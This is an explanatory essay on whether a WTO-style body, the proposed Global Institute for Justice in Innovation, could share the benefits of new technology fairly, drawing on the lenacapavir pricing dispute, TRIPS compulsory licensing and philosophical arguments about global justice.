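# Could an international body modelled on the WTO share the benefits of powerful technology fairly?

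## The proposal and the institutions it borrows from

The Global Institute for Justice in Innovation (GIJI) is a proposed international organisation that would speed the spread of important inventions to people who lack them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, the legal scholar Tony Cole and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed it in 2009. They modelled it partly on the World Trade Organization (WTO), the treaty body, founded in 1995, in which member states negotiate trade rules and bring disputes over them. No government has set the GIJI up, but the three sketched who would vote, who would pay and who would hear appeals. Their proposal is therefore a useful test of whether an international body of this kind could share the benefits of powerful technology fairly.

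### The case of lenacapavir

Lenacapavir is an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months at a time. It nearly eliminated new infections in two studies of people at high risk, according to AsiaOne's *Approval of a cheap version of HIV-prevention shot lenacapavir raises hopes* (2026). The American company Gilead Sciences holds the patent and lists the drug in the United States at $28,218 a year before insurance. Generic versions from other manufacturers should cost $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries. Manufacturing costs don't explain this gap of about 700 to one. A technical brief from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2025) cited research that puts them under $100 a year, falling to around $40 if enough people take the drug.

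The $40 copies exist because Gilead signed royalty-free agreements in October 2024 with six manufacturers based in Egypt, India and Pakistan. The manufacturers may sell only in 120 listed countries. *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026) describes these countries as having high rates of HIV and few resources. American regulators approved the first generic 16 months after they approved Gilead's own version for prevention. Unitaid, the global health agency that helped to fund the generic, announced in *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) that the first supplies have since reached Zambia.

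Brazil is not on the list, although it hosted clinical trials of the drug. In July 2026 its health ministry offered up to $400 per treatment, which it said was as much as ten times the price in countries with a similar economic profile. Gilead did not accept, according to Bahia Notícias' *Farmacêutica recusa oferta do Brasil por injeção semestral contra HIV*. Brazil's price regulator later set a ceiling of R$20,900, or roughly $4,100. The drug was not yet on sale when Bahia Notícias' *Injeção semestral contra HIV terá preço máximo de R$ 20,9 mil* reported the ceiling. In November, *HIV-Prophylaxe in Brasilien* (Prange de Oliveira, 2026) described an artist in São Paulo who got her first injection by joining a study.

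Gilead denies that it is blocking anyone and says its licences are the fastest and most sustainable way to widen access. It has signed a memorandum with Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute, to look at making the drug in the region. In September 2026 it also agreed a purchasing route with the Pan American Health Organization for Latin American countries that its licences do not cover. The Make Medicines Affordable campaign objected in *A pathway is not access* (2026) that the announcement gave no price, volumes or delivery dates.

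Under this arrangement, 120 countries are getting a new drug years sooner than they once would have, but some people are left out. A single company decided which countries to include, and the GIJI would take part of that decision away from the company.

### Patents, prices and licences

A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Governments grant patents because research is expensive and copying is often cheap. If rivals could copy a new drug as soon as it went on sale, they would push the price down to the cost of production, and the inventor would never recover the money spent on research, including on drugs that failed.

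This arrangement hurts buyers with little money. Suppose a drug costs $40 to make, 100 people would each pay up to $1,000 for it, and another 900 would each pay up to $60. A seller without competitors who charges $1,000 makes a profit of 100 × $960, or $96,000. At $60 everybody buys, but the profit is only 1,000 × $20, or $20,000. So the seller charges $1,000, and this monopoly pricing leaves 900 people without a drug for which they would have paid more than it costs to make. With competition, the price would fall towards $40 and all 1,000 would buy, but almost nothing would remain to pay for research.

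A seller can escape the dilemma by charging different groups different prices, provided it can keep the groups apart. Gilead does roughly this with its list of countries. This is harder in a country like Brazil, which has many poor patients and also a lucrative market. That may be why sellers leave such countries out of cheap deals, though this is only a guess.

In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (IILJ, *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, 2009), Buchanan, Cole and Keohane use "monopoly pricing" broadly, to include a patent holder's refusal to sell in a market at all because it cannot get the price it wants there.

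Another manufacturer can legally make a product still under patent in two ways. A voluntary licence is the patent holder's permission on agreed terms, as in Gilead's deals with the six manufacturers. A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make or sell the product without the patent holder's consent, in return for payment. MSF wants governments to use this power if Gilead doesn't act. In its July 2026 statement, carried in allAfrica's *Gilead, Governments Must Make HIV Prevention Medicine More Accessible* (2026), MSF points out that Brazil has used such legal tools before. MSF is both a campaigner in this dispute and a would-be customer, and it says Gilead refuses to sell it the drug directly.

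### Inventions that do not spread, and inventions that nobody makes

Lenacapavir in Brazil is an example of what Buchanan, Cole and Keohane call the diffusion problem, in which a useful invention reaches disadvantaged people too slowly or not at all. In their account, people who could have escaped a disease or a disadvantage remain stuck with it. The invention may also create new injustice, because those who get it first can gain political power over the rest or shut them out of the most important kinds of economic cooperation.

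The creation problem, by contrast, is that an invention poor people need is never made because it would not be profitable. A drug company has little reason to look for a cure for a disease that affects only people with no money, and licensing, whether voluntary or compulsory, cannot help when there is no drug to license.

Solving one of the two problems can worsen the other. Lower prices help an existing drug spread, but they also shrink the reward for inventing the next one. A rival scheme by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, called Patent 2 in its first version and later the Health Impact Fund, is meant to solve both with one payment system. The GIJI is designed mainly for diffusion. It would add prizes, grants and longer patents for inventions that promote justice as secondary measures, and its proponents concede that a revised version of Pogge's scheme might do more for creation.

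They also considered banning inventions that would deepen inequality, but rejected the idea. Nobody can predict well which inventions those will be, and research that one country prohibits tends to move to another.

### What the WTO does

The members of the WTO are governments. A company cannot join or bring a case itself, so it has to persuade its home state to bring one. Members normally decide by consensus, meaning a decision passes if no member present formally objects. In principle, any one of them can block a new rule.

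When one WTO member accuses another of breaking the rules, a panel of experts hears the complaint. The WTO's founding agreements also provide for an appeal to a standing Appellate Body, which stopped taking appeals in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. A final ruling binds the losing state under international law but does not apply directly in its domestic law. If a panel finds that a country's patent statute breaks WTO rules, for example, the statute stays in force until the country's own legislature changes it. If the country refuses to comply, the WTO may permit the winning side to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. European Union members, by contrast, must let certain common rules apply directly in their courts.

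The WTO matters for medicines because of TRIPS, its agreement on intellectual property. TRIPS sets minimum standards for patents and other intellectual property in every WTO member, including a patent term of at least 20 years from the date of application. The poorest members have long grace periods.

TRIPS also permits compulsory licences. Article 31 attaches a dozen procedural conditions, and the IILJ text of the GIJI article singles out four of them:

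- The government must judge each product on its own merits. It cannot license "all pharmaceuticals" at a stroke.
- Somebody must first have tried to get a licence from the patent holder on reasonable commercial terms, except in a national emergency or similar urgency.
- The patent holder must receive "adequate remuneration", a phrase on whose meaning there is no clear agreement.
- A higher authority must be able to review the decision.

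TRIPS does not limit the reasons for which a state may grant such a licence, and WTO members confirmed this in the Doha Declaration of 2001. So Brazil already has the legal power to license lenacapavir. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane think this power is weaker than it seems, because a poor state that uses it acts alone, and the rich states where most patent holders are based can press it to stop. They also think the patent holder has no assurance of fair payment, since it would depend on its home government to pursue a claim. They propose moving the decision on licensing to a body in which both sides have seats.

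### What the GIJI would be

The GIJI would be a permanent organisation, created by a treaty among states, with its own staff, assembly, fund and tribunal. Its main power, called the licensing option, would be to authorise compulsory licences, country by country, for inventions that spread too slowly. Under the proposal, an invention spreads too slowly if it is failing to bring about large gains in justice that it could achieve, or if its limited spread is making existing injustices worse. The GIJI would act only on evidence that compulsory licences and competition would remove the obstacle, since some inventions spread slowly because they aren't very good. The authors expect that the threat of a licence would usually be enough and that actual licences, the last of several stages, would be rare.

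In the case of lenacapavir, the staff would have to establish that the drug is reaching Brazilians too slowly and that Gilead's pricing is the cause. The assembly could then authorise a licence for Brazil alone, for a fixed number of years, and Brazil would decide whether to use it. Gilead would receive compensation from the GIJI's fund and would keep its patent everywhere else, including the United States.

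The authors take the legal form from the WTO. Member states would make a treaty, and the GIJI's decisions would have force between states but change nothing inside a country until its own authorities acted. They argue that this limits the loss of national sovereignty. Their Appellate Tribunal, modelled roughly on the WTO's Appellate Body, would have long-serving judges who hear cases in public and publish their reasons.

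The GIJI's funding would be modelled on the World Bank's. Members of the Bank's main lending arm subscribe capital but do not hand over most of it. In the paper's summary, a fifth of each subscription is available for ordinary obligations and the other four fifths are a reserve backing the Bank's loans. GIJI members would promise large sums according to their ability to pay, and the GIJI would draw on these pledges when it had to compensate a patent holder.

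The authors model the seats in the GIJI's assembly on the fund under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Rich and poor states have equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee, which has only fourteen members. The authors think it has worked much better than the climate negotiations, where every state takes part. The assembly would copy this equal split and add seats for charities that serve disadvantaged people and for firms that hold patents.

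The GIJI is therefore only partly modelled on the WTO. The WTO has no seats for companies or charities, and it would seek consensus where a GIJI assembly would authorise licences by a special majority. A patent holder could also argue its own case before the GIJI's tribunal. The GIJI mostly borrows the WTO's idea that states can bind themselves to common rules and judges while each keeps final authority over its own law.

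### How the proposal developed, and what it covers

The *Journal of Political Philosophy* published the article online in 2009 and in print in 2011. Keohane was due to present it at the New York University seminar in November 2009. Buchanan's book *Beyond Humanity?*, also published in 2011, applies the GIJI in its last chapter to biomedical enhancement, the use of medicine to improve normal human capacities such as memory or immunity. Wiley republished the article as a chapter, "Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation" (Buchanan, Cole and Keohane 2015), in the volume *Political Theory Without Borders*.

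The original article intended the GIJI to cover more than medicines. Its examples of inventions that can promote justice include cheap calculators, mobile phones and phone cameras that let citizens record the police. "Transformative technology" in this wide sense covers anything that can greatly change what people are able to do, from a drug that stops an epidemic to artificial intelligence (AI). The article does not discuss AI, but later proposals address how to share its gains. The GIJI's main tool, patent licensing, also works better for some inventions than others. A licence lets a competent manufacturer copy a pill, but it doesn't supply the know-how that a company keeps secret. The article addresses this problem in a footnote, suggesting that the GIJI might pay the patent holder extra to cooperate.

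A price of $40 a year does not ensure that patients get the drug. Saiqa Mullick of Wits RHI, a health research institute that helped bring the generic forward, told Cullinan that countries also need health systems ready to offer the injection and staff who are confident in giving it. Critics of technology sharing have much broader doubts. Some argue that poverty comes mainly from bad government, so new technology does little for people whose state cannot or will not use it. Others point to market position, meaning a firm's or country's place in production and trade. A country may use a technology everywhere while most of the profit goes abroad. A related objection is that whoever owns a technology can change or withdraw the terms on which everyone else uses it.

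## Why unequal access to technology might be unjust

Before governments let an international body override patents, they need a reason to think that slow access to inventions is unjust and not merely unfortunate. Plenty of unequal access is harmless. A person with last year's phone, for example, suffers no injustice. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane therefore have to explain which gaps are unjust in a way that convinces governments that do not share a theory of justice.

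### The argument step by step

The premises in the IILJ text of their article are roughly these:

1. Theories of justice conflict, and philosophers are unlikely to settle the conflict soon.
2. Most of these theories still condemn extreme deprivation, at least where the people who suffer it neither deserved nor chose it.
3. Exclusion from the most important forms of cooperation is also unjust, and so is domination through very unequal political power, even where nobody is destitute.
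4. The slow spread of a powerful invention can prolong deprivation, shut people out or let some people dominate others.
5. A well-designed institution can speed up the spread without violating inventors' moral rights or discouraging invention too much.
6. States therefore have a reason of justice to create one.

Some philosophers judge policies by their results and others by whether they respect rights. Libertarians reject the rights to welfare that others accept, and egalitarians disagree about whether to equalise well-being, opportunities or resources. The authors try to avoid these disputes by starting from extreme deprivation, a case in which most of these theories lead to the same conclusion. They define it as lacking adequate food, shelter or safe water, living under the threat of violence, as civilians do in war zones, or having a serious preventable disease, which clearly includes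 HIV infection.

But people who agree that deprivation is unjust may disagree about who must end it. A libertarian may think a preventable epidemic is terrible and still deny that anyone may take away part of a company's patent rights to stop it. The paper calls extreme deprivation only "presumptively" unjust, which allows for this objection.

The authors use a thought experiment to argue that exclusion can also be a matter of justice. Suppose that drugs or genetic changes greatly improve people's thinking and communication, and that people who have them start working together in a new and very productive way. Most of the population joins in, but the rest, whom the authors call the "newly disabled", can take part only at the margins or not at all. American disability law requires public buildings such as courthouses to have ramps, and a person in a wheelchair can rightly complain if she cannot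 get in, however comfortable her life is otherwise. If her exclusion is a matter of justice, they argue, then so is the exclusion of people who lack a powerful technology. The authors count literacy as a cognitive enhancement too, and an adult who cannot read is already at a great disadvantage in most modern economies.

The analogy may support less than they want, though. The American law requires "reasonable accommodation", such as a ramp for someone who can't walk, rather than a cure. A society could accommodate people who lack a new technology by keeping older ways of doing things open, for instance by accepting paper forms from people without internet access. That would meet the complaint without spreading the technology. The law also governs relations among people in one country, so showing that Americans owe the same to Zambians takes a further argument.

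One argument is that unequal access to technology might be unjust because it can let some people dominate others. American women's lack of a right to vote before 1920 was an injustice whether or not it also made some of them poor. By the same reasoning, it would be unjust for a few people to gain far more influence over national politics through a new communications technology, even if everybody else lived well.

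They also have a tactical reason for including exclusion and domination alongside deprivation. They think deprivation is the main worry in poor countries, while people in rich countries may care more about inequality, and the GIJI could not work without rich countries. They don't say whether deprivation should come first. An institution with a limited budget would eventually have to answer that question, since it might have to choose between a malaria drug and a memory drug.

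None of this makes Gilead a wrongdoer. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane do not believe that innovators have any special moral obligation to promote justice by spreading their products. Their complaint is about the patent system, which they treat as a tool that serves several values and that governments can adjust. The only claim they need to make about inventors is that their moral rights, whatever these are, do not rule out a limited compulsory licence. They do not try to persuade people who believe in a sweeping natural right to one's own creations, who would also find it hard to accept existing patent law, since every patent expires.

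One reason to spread inventions rather than ban them is that research tends to escape a ban, as gene therapy and embryonic stem cell research did. A voluntary halt would also fail, because each laboratory could gain by carrying on while the others stopped. A ban might also block a technology that would have reduced injustice. Some cognitive drugs, for example, seem to work best for people who start with lower ability, so they could narrow the gap if those people got them.

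### The size of a gap and its effects

On this account, a gap in access to technology is unjust because of its effects on people, not its size alone. A billionaire with a private spacecraft is further ahead of everyone else than a trader who owns the only phone in a village, but the phone may give the trader more power over the neighbours. Philosophers who value equality for its own sake will find this account too lenient. Its defenders can reply that they are looking for a starting point that such philosophers share with their opponents, and that the injustice of a large gap with no bad effects is unlikely to be one.

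Judging by effects has a practical drawback, because effects can take years to show. Suppose a new enhancement comes out every five years and each one takes fifteen years to become cheap. Every enhancement eventually reaches the poor, but they are always three behind, and the people ahead can use each lead to gain the next. The GIJI's staff might miss this pattern, since they would have to examine each product on its own merits to comply with TRIPS. A large and lasting gap may therefore be worth treating as a warning sign, even if only its effects are unjust.

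Sometimes a technology also benefits people who don't have it. In *Beyond Humanity?* Buchanan gives the example of stronger immunity, which benefits neighbours too because people who have it pass on fewer infections. But a drug that helps one applicant beat another to a job may leave the loser worse off than if nobody had taken it. Unequal access to that drug is much harder to defend than unequal access to one that strengthens immunity, even if both cost the same and reach the same share of the population.

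### What people owe one another across borders

Nearly every argument so far could apply to inequality within a single country. Supporters of an international body must also show that people in rich states owe something to people in poor ones.

Peter Singer gave a simple argument for this in 1972, after a famine in East Bengal. As the political theorist Charles Beitz recounts in *Fifty Years of Global Justice* (2018), Singer held that if we can prevent something bad without suffering anything comparably bad, we ought to do it, however far away the victims are. That would easily require us to provide a $40 drug. But a duty to relieve suffering leaves open how much inequality is acceptable once the suffering has stopped.

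More demanding arguments start from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls held that economic inequalities are just only if they make the worst-off group better off than it would otherwise be, a rule he called the difference principle. He applied it only within a state. By 1975 Beitz had objected that Rawls's own reasoning also supports applying it across borders. Rawls saw justice as a matter of dividing the gains people make by cooperating, and the world economy is also a system of cooperation, with a division of labour and common rules. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, whose rival plan for medicines came up earlier, added that nationality is an accident of birth, like race or class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes his conclusion that a global order is justified only if its inequalities tend to make the worst-off people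 as well off as they could be under any feasible order.

Philosophers call this position cosmopolitan. Under it, the present patent system would be unjust if any workable alternative did more for the world's poorest people. The GIJI proposal rests on a much weaker claim, which makes it easier for governments to accept but also open to the criticism that it is too timid.

Brian Barry, another political philosopher, objected that trade is the wrong kind of cooperation. Europeans and Asians once traded spices without joining a common society that had to share its gains fairly. This objection is a good one for the spice trade, but it seems weaker for TRIPS because WTO members, unlike the spice traders, live under a common rule that obliges each of them to protect patents inside its own territory.

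Rawls never accepted the extension. In *The Law of Peoples* he argued that well-governed societies have a duty to help those too poor or badly organised to govern themselves decently. This duty ends once every society has decent institutions, whatever gap in wealth remains. He also thought a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and institutions, a view Pogge disputes.

In 2005, Thomas Nagel drew a sharper line between what we owe fellow citizens and what we owe foreigners. *Justice, Authority, and the World Order* (Walton 2009) divides Nagel's argument into two parts. The first is about assurance. A just scheme needs nearly everyone to comply, because a few defectors can unravel it, and only a sovereign can make them comply. The world as a whole has no sovereign. In the second part, Nagel argues that a state forces its citizens to obey its laws and also makes those laws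 in their name, so each citizen is entitled to ask why the laws leave some people so much worse off than others. Foreigners do not stand in this relation to the state, so in Nagel's view they cannot demand the same justification. He still thinks that everyone has basic human rights and that we owe humanitarian help to people in desperate need.

The argument seems to imply that people under a dictator have a weaker claim to equality than citizens of a democracy, because they bear less responsibility for the laws. This implication, which a student and a professor raised in a class discussion recorded in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), is surely backwards. Walton makes a similar point with an imaginary tyrant who builds monuments to himself while his people starve. Their country is plainly unjust, although nobody authorised the tyrant to rule. Walton concludes that justice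 must apply wherever a body enforces rules that people cannot avoid, and that the WTO is such a body.

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel make the same objection in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006; roughly, "No justice outside the state?"). They argue that leaving the WTO is not a real option for a government, even though the rules allow it, because the country would lose access to world markets. A defender of Nagel can answer that losing a market is quite different from being forced to obey by the police, and that WTO rulings affect citizens only through their own legislatures. Philosophers still disagree about which kinds of pressure create duties of justice.

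Even if Nagel is right, much of the case for the GIJI still holds. Preventable disease falls under the humanitarian duties he accepts, so his view gives rich states a reason to help get lenacapavir to people who need it. His view does weaken the arguments about exclusion and domination when the people with better access to technology live in one country and those with worse access live in another. A GIJI on Nagel's terms would be more like an emergency health agency than a general institute for innovation.

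### Capabilities and the right to share in science

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. People with the same goods can have very unequal capabilities. Papaioannou (2012), in *Innovation and Development in Search of a Political Theory of Justice*, borrows the example that taking part in community life may require a car in the rural United States but only a bicycle in rural Bangladesh. On this view, a licence or even a delivery of medicine is worth little if nobody can use it, as when a clinic has a drug in stock but no nurse to inject it.

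Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, among them life, bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and holds that everybody should reach a minimum level of each. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2024) sets out her ten principles for the world as a whole. Under these principles, prosperous nations should give a substantial portion of their GDP to poorer ones, and multinational companies should promote capabilities in the regions where they operate. Here she differs from Buchanan, Cole and Keohane. If companies have such responsibilities, Gilead may owe something to Brazil, which hosted trials of its drug, even if no international body asks for it.

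Sahebi and Formosa also point out that much of the mineral extraction and labour behind AI takes place in low- and middle-income countries, whose people may miss out on the benefits. This supports their claim to a share based on what they contribute, not only on what they need. Beitz similarly argues that people who cooperate to produce something should share the gains fairly.

Supporters of sharing can also appeal to international law. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and a 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights contains a similar right. Sun, in *Reinvigorating the Human Right to Technology*, traces the right to the Second World War, after which its drafters wanted technology to serve humanity rather than harm it. The right has hardly been used since, and some lawyers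 call it a "sleeping beauty". Sun blames its vague content, weak enforcement and governments' focus on intellectual property instead. He also thinks human rights law suits the right badly because it mostly protects individuals. He would make the right a collective one that members of the public could assert in their national courts.

This right is attractive to supporters of a GIJI because states have already recognised it, so supporters do not have to refute Nagel first. But it does not specify how quickly an invention must spread or who must pay. The second paragraph of Article 27 also protects authors' moral and material interests in their scientific work, so a patent holder can appeal to the same article.

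### Whether inventors need the profit

Every proposal so far assumes that inventors, or the companies behind them, need the prospect of profit. Papaioannou challenges this assumption with an argument from the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen. Defenders of high rewards say that talented people innovate less for modest pay, which leaves poor people worse off, so inequality is good for the poor. Cohen tests such arguments by imagining one person making them to another, face to face. In his best-known example, someone argues that "Children should be with their parents, and the parents will not get their child back unless they pay, so they should pay." This sounds reasonable from a friend of the family, but very different from the kidnapper, who makes the second claim true by his own choice.

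On this reasoning, a talented inventor who says "you will have no new medicines unless I become rich" is in a similar position. The prediction may be correct, but it is a poor justification among people who regard one another as members of a community, because the inventor helps to make it correct. Papaioannou thinks both Pogge's fund and the GIJI fail this test, because both keep profit as the reason to innovate. He also doubts that powerful states would let a body like the GIJI act against their interests.

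He would instead direct innovation towards basic needs, which the people who have them would help define. He would abolish the present intellectual property system and rely more on recognition and on inventors' wish to achieve something. As evidence he points to Cuba, where the public health system and the domestic biotechnology industry together produced a vaccine against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a bacterium that can cause meningitis in children. He also credits Brazil's public health system with making it possible to control dengue and other endemic diseases.

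Buchanan, Cole and Keohane have a fairly strong reply. Cohen's test may show that people who hold out for profit are behaving unjustly, but it doesn't provide a way to stop them, and a treaty has to work with companies as they are. Their argument is also addressed to people who find the patent system broadly acceptable, so they only need to show that the GIJI would improve on it.

Laboratories, clinical trials and failed drugs need money even if scientists need no financial reward. Lever and Timmermann (2025), in *Justice in global intellectual property governance*, note that the people who produce patentable ideas are generally employees who sign over their rights to the company, so profits from a patent go largely to investors. This partly supports Papaioannou, since many inventors evidently work without owning the patent. But investors get no glory from a vaccine and will want a return.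 Without patents, someone else would have to supply the capital, most likely governments. Cuba and Brazil show that public systems can do this for some diseases, but two national examples are weak evidence that public money would replace private investment across the world.

### Three tests of fairness

A plan for sharing technology can be generous but unfair, for instance if the giver alone decides who benefits. It therefore helps to ask three separate questions about any such plan: who gets access, who has a say, and what inventors are owed.

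Access should be judged by whether an invention reaches the people who are deprived, excluded or under someone else's power without it, and whether it arrives soon enough to prevent that harm. Supporters of the capabilities approach would add that people must be able to use it. Gilead's licences do fairly well by this standard in the 120 countries on its list, provided that clinics can deliver the injections, but they do not help people in Brazil, which is not on the list. A cosmopolitan would apply a stricter standard and ask whether another arrangement would do more for the world's poorest people.

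Having a say means that people who live under the rules can influence how governments write and apply them. Lever and Timmermann argue that the present rules on intellectual property don't meet this standard, because powerful countries moved the negotiations to forums that suited them and used their greater legal expertise to shut out dissenters. Sahebi and Formosa similarly object that the European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China write AI rules that other countries must follow in practice. Lever and Timmermann also discuss people who hardly take part in the global market, such as indigenous communities that want to keep outsiders from appropriating their knowledge. These people are neither patent holders nor paying customers, so a body that consults only those two groups will overlook them. Even where Gilead's list does well on access, it gives people little say,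 because the company chose the countries.

It is harder to say what inventors are owed. Lever and Timmermann separate control rights, which let an owner decide who may use an invention, from income rights, which let the owner profit from it. A compulsory licence takes away some control but can leave much of the income, and it need not affect inventors' interest in recognition. How much income is fair remains open. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane defend patents but do not think a company is always owed the full monopoly price. They want companies to receive a substantial but not exorbitant return, and they accept that a range of prices could be reasonable. Papaioannou wants to abolish patents but would still pay inventors for their time and effort, and would add prizes and public recognition.

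## How the threat of a compulsory licence would work

Before the GIJI authorised a compulsory licence, the firm would get several warnings, and it could stop the procedure at nearly every stage by making its product easier to obtain. Whether it would do so depends largely on how much it could earn by refusing. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane want a firm that loses its monopoly to receive fair compensation, but higher compensation would weaken the threat.

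### From watchlist to licence

In the IILJ text of their article, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The GIJI puts an invention on a watchlist because it seems to be spreading too slowly.
2. It notifies the producer privately.
3. If access does not improve, it warns publicly that the product may face compulsory licensing.
4. If the producer still makes no significant effort, the head of the GIJI announces a proposal that names the patents, the country and the period. Interested parties have perhaps 45 or 60 days to comment, and the GIJI must give a reasoned response.
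5. The GIJI reissues the proposal and the Assembly, which meets once a year, votes on it.
6. If the Assembly authorises a licence, the firm has one last period in which to change its policies.
7. The country decides whether to issue the licence.

A licence would apply only in particular countries and last between one year and about ten, depending on how long the product takes to spread and how long the licensed manufacturers need to earn an adequate return. The GIJI would choose the manufacturers, charge them little or nothing, and distribute licences so that competition lowers the product's price.

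Each member state would have to pass a law letting its authorities issue the licences that the GIJI authorises. States would also keep their existing power to license a patent without asking the GIJI, though the authors think a government would find such a licence hard to defend in public. They see that difficulty as protecting firms from opportunistic governments. It could also hurt a government that needed to act quickly, because a firm could respond to any national licence by asking why the government hadn't gone to the GIJI first.

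Going to the GIJI could take a long time. The authors suggest no length for the private notice, the public warning or the last chance. If each lasted six months, and a proposal with a 60-day comment period just missed the annual meeting, the procedure would take about two years and eight months. Voluntary licences can be much faster, as the 16-month wait for generic lenacapavir shows. The authors say a national emergency might require a rapid order, but they don't describe a quicker route.

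### How much to pay the patent holder

The paper considers payments ranging from nothing to the full market value of the patent. Paying nothing would frighten firms the most, but the paper rejects this option because it would discourage invention, because TRIPS and many investment treaties require some compensation, and because the rich countries where most inventive firms are based would never ratify a treaty that allowed it.

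Their worry about invention is greatest for products meant for poor people, since those are the products the GIJI would license. It applies even if the GIJI pays partial compensation. A company choosing between a malaria drug and a baldness drug can be fairly sure that the GIJI won't license the baldness drug, so any payment below the expected profit on the malaria drug pushes the company towards the baldness drug. The authors concede that paying less than the monopoly price could discourage innovation somewhat, and suggest that the GIJI might also subsidise the creation of promising drugs.

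If the GIJI paid full market value for licences, firms would keep inventing and would probably support the scheme. But voters would dislike public money being spent on monopoly prices, and the GIJI could afford few licences. A firm certain of receiving its whole monopoly profit would also have no reason to lower its price.

The proposal therefore calls for a "fair price" somewhere in between and leaves the method of calculating it to the GIJI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) offers a possible method. It lets the European Commission grant a compulsory licence for the whole Union during a declared crisis. In setting the payment, the Commission should consider the revenue the licensed manufacturer expects, what reasonable parties would have agreed voluntarily, any public money that helped to develop the invention, and how far the patent holder has already recovered its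 research costs. A similar method would let the GIJI pay less for an old drug that has earned back its costs than for a new one. However, the GIJI would depend on firms for much of the information about those costs.

Under the European law, the licensed manufacturer pays the patent holder. The GIJI would instead pay the patent holder directly, because manufacturers would otherwise add the royalty to the price. If a product costs $10 to make and the royalty is $4, competition can't bring the price below $14, and people who can afford only $12 go without. Direct payment avoids this by moving the cost of the royalty from patients to the GIJI's member states.

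### When a firm would give in

An invented example can test the claim that the GIJI would rarely have to carry out its threat. Suppose a product costs $10 to make. In one country, 1 million buyers will pay $100 for it and 8 million more can pay only $15, but the firm must set one price. At $100 it earns 1 million × $90, or $90 million. At $15 it earns 9 million × $5, or $45 million. Without the threat of a licence, the firm charges $100, and 8 million people go without the product.

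Now suppose that the firm may face a compulsory licence. If the country issues one, competition pushes the price to $10, so the firm earns nothing from sales and receives $20 million in compensation. Call the chance of a licence *p*. A firm that keeps the high price can then expect, on average:

$90 million × (1 − *p*) + $20 million × *p*

If the firm cuts its price, it is certain to make $45 million. The two options are worth the same when *p* is 45/70, or about 64%. A firm that cares only about average profit therefore cuts its price only if it thinks a licence is more likely than that. If compensation is *C* million dollars, the threshold is 45/(90 − *C*).

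| Compensation | The firm cuts its price if it puts the chance of a licence above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| $4.5 million | 53% |
| $20 million | 64% |
| $40 million | 90% |
| $45 million or more | No chance is high enough |

The $4.5 million is a 5% royalty on 9 million sales at $10. The authors describe royalties of 2–5% as conventional for compulsory licences and want the GIJI to pay more. In this example, paying more would weaken the threat, and compensation of $45 million or more would make it useless, because the firm would do at least as well by waiting for the licence.

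One possible reply is that a GIJI licence would also be more likely than one from a poor state acting alone. A firm that sees a 20% chance of a licence paying $4.5 million will keep its price high, but it will lower the price if it sees a 70% chance of one paying $20 million. Fairer compensation therefore has to come with greater certainty that the licence will be issued.

Licences could be rare even if the percentages are high, because the percentages are the chances of a licence if the firm refuses to give way. If every firm believed the threat, the GIJI might never have to carry it out. But a new institution has no record, so some firms would probably test it, and it would have to grant a few licences early on. After several years without a licence, a firm might also wonder whether others had complied or the Assembly couldn't agree.

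Bad publicity would strengthen the threat. Suppose that keeping the high price after a public warning costs the firm $10 million in lost goodwill. With compensation of $20 million, the threshold falls from 64% to 50%. The paper cites campaigns over the price of AIDS drugs, which hurt the reputations of large drug companies at the start of the century. An industrial components company that few voters have heard of would have less to lose.

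Giving the firm a last chance after the Assembly's vote creates a different problem, because the firm has little reason apart from publicity to lower its price before then. If the profits in the example are annual, each extra year at the high price is worth another $45 million to the firm. It could charge $100 throughout the procedure and drop to $15 just before the country issues the licence. The GIJI would have brought the price down without a licence, but 8 million people would have waited years for it. Shorter stages would reduce the wait, although firms need some time to expand production.

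The example also depends on the firm charging everyone a single price. If it could charge the two groups different prices, it would earn $90 million from one and $40 million from the other, and would supply both without any threat. The licensing option is therefore most useful in a country where a firm can't charge rich and poor buyers different prices.

### Whether a GIJI licence would comply with TRIPS

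A country that issued a GIJI licence would still have to obey TRIPS. The GIJI's designers argue that such a licence would meet the conditions in Article 31, but the official WTO text supports this claim better on some points than on others.

The GIJI would examine one product at a time, so it would easily satisfy Article 31(a), which rules out blanket licences.

Article 31(b) normally requires a prior request to the patent holder. The authors think the GIJI's long discussions with the firm would usually meet this requirement, but the text says the "proposed user", which would be the manufacturer, must make the effort. The GIJI could fix this by having its chosen manufacturers ask the patent holder for a licence before the Assembly votes. Governments may also waive the requirement for public non-commercial use, which might cover a health ministry buying medicine for its own clinics.

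Article 31(h) requires "adequate remuneration", which the authors say the GIJI would provide by paying more than the conventional royalty. That seems reasonable, and the article doesn't specify who must pay, so an international fund could probably do it.

Articles 31(i) and (j) are harder to satisfy. They require that a higher authority be able to review both the legality of the licence and the amount of the payment. The authors accept that a country's own legal system may not offer an appeal, but they think the GIJI's Appellate Tribunal is enough. An international tribunal may not qualify, however, because the authority must be "in that Member", meaning the WTO member that granted the licence. The tribunal's proposed task of checking whether the GIJI followed due process is also narrower than checking whether it paid enough.

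The European Union avoids this difficulty because it is itself a WTO member, and its Court of Justice can review both the licence and the payment. GIJI members could let patent holders appeal to national courts, though this would add delay. The paper's ideal solution is an amendment to TRIPS that protects GIJI licences from WTO claims, but other WTO members would have to agree to it.

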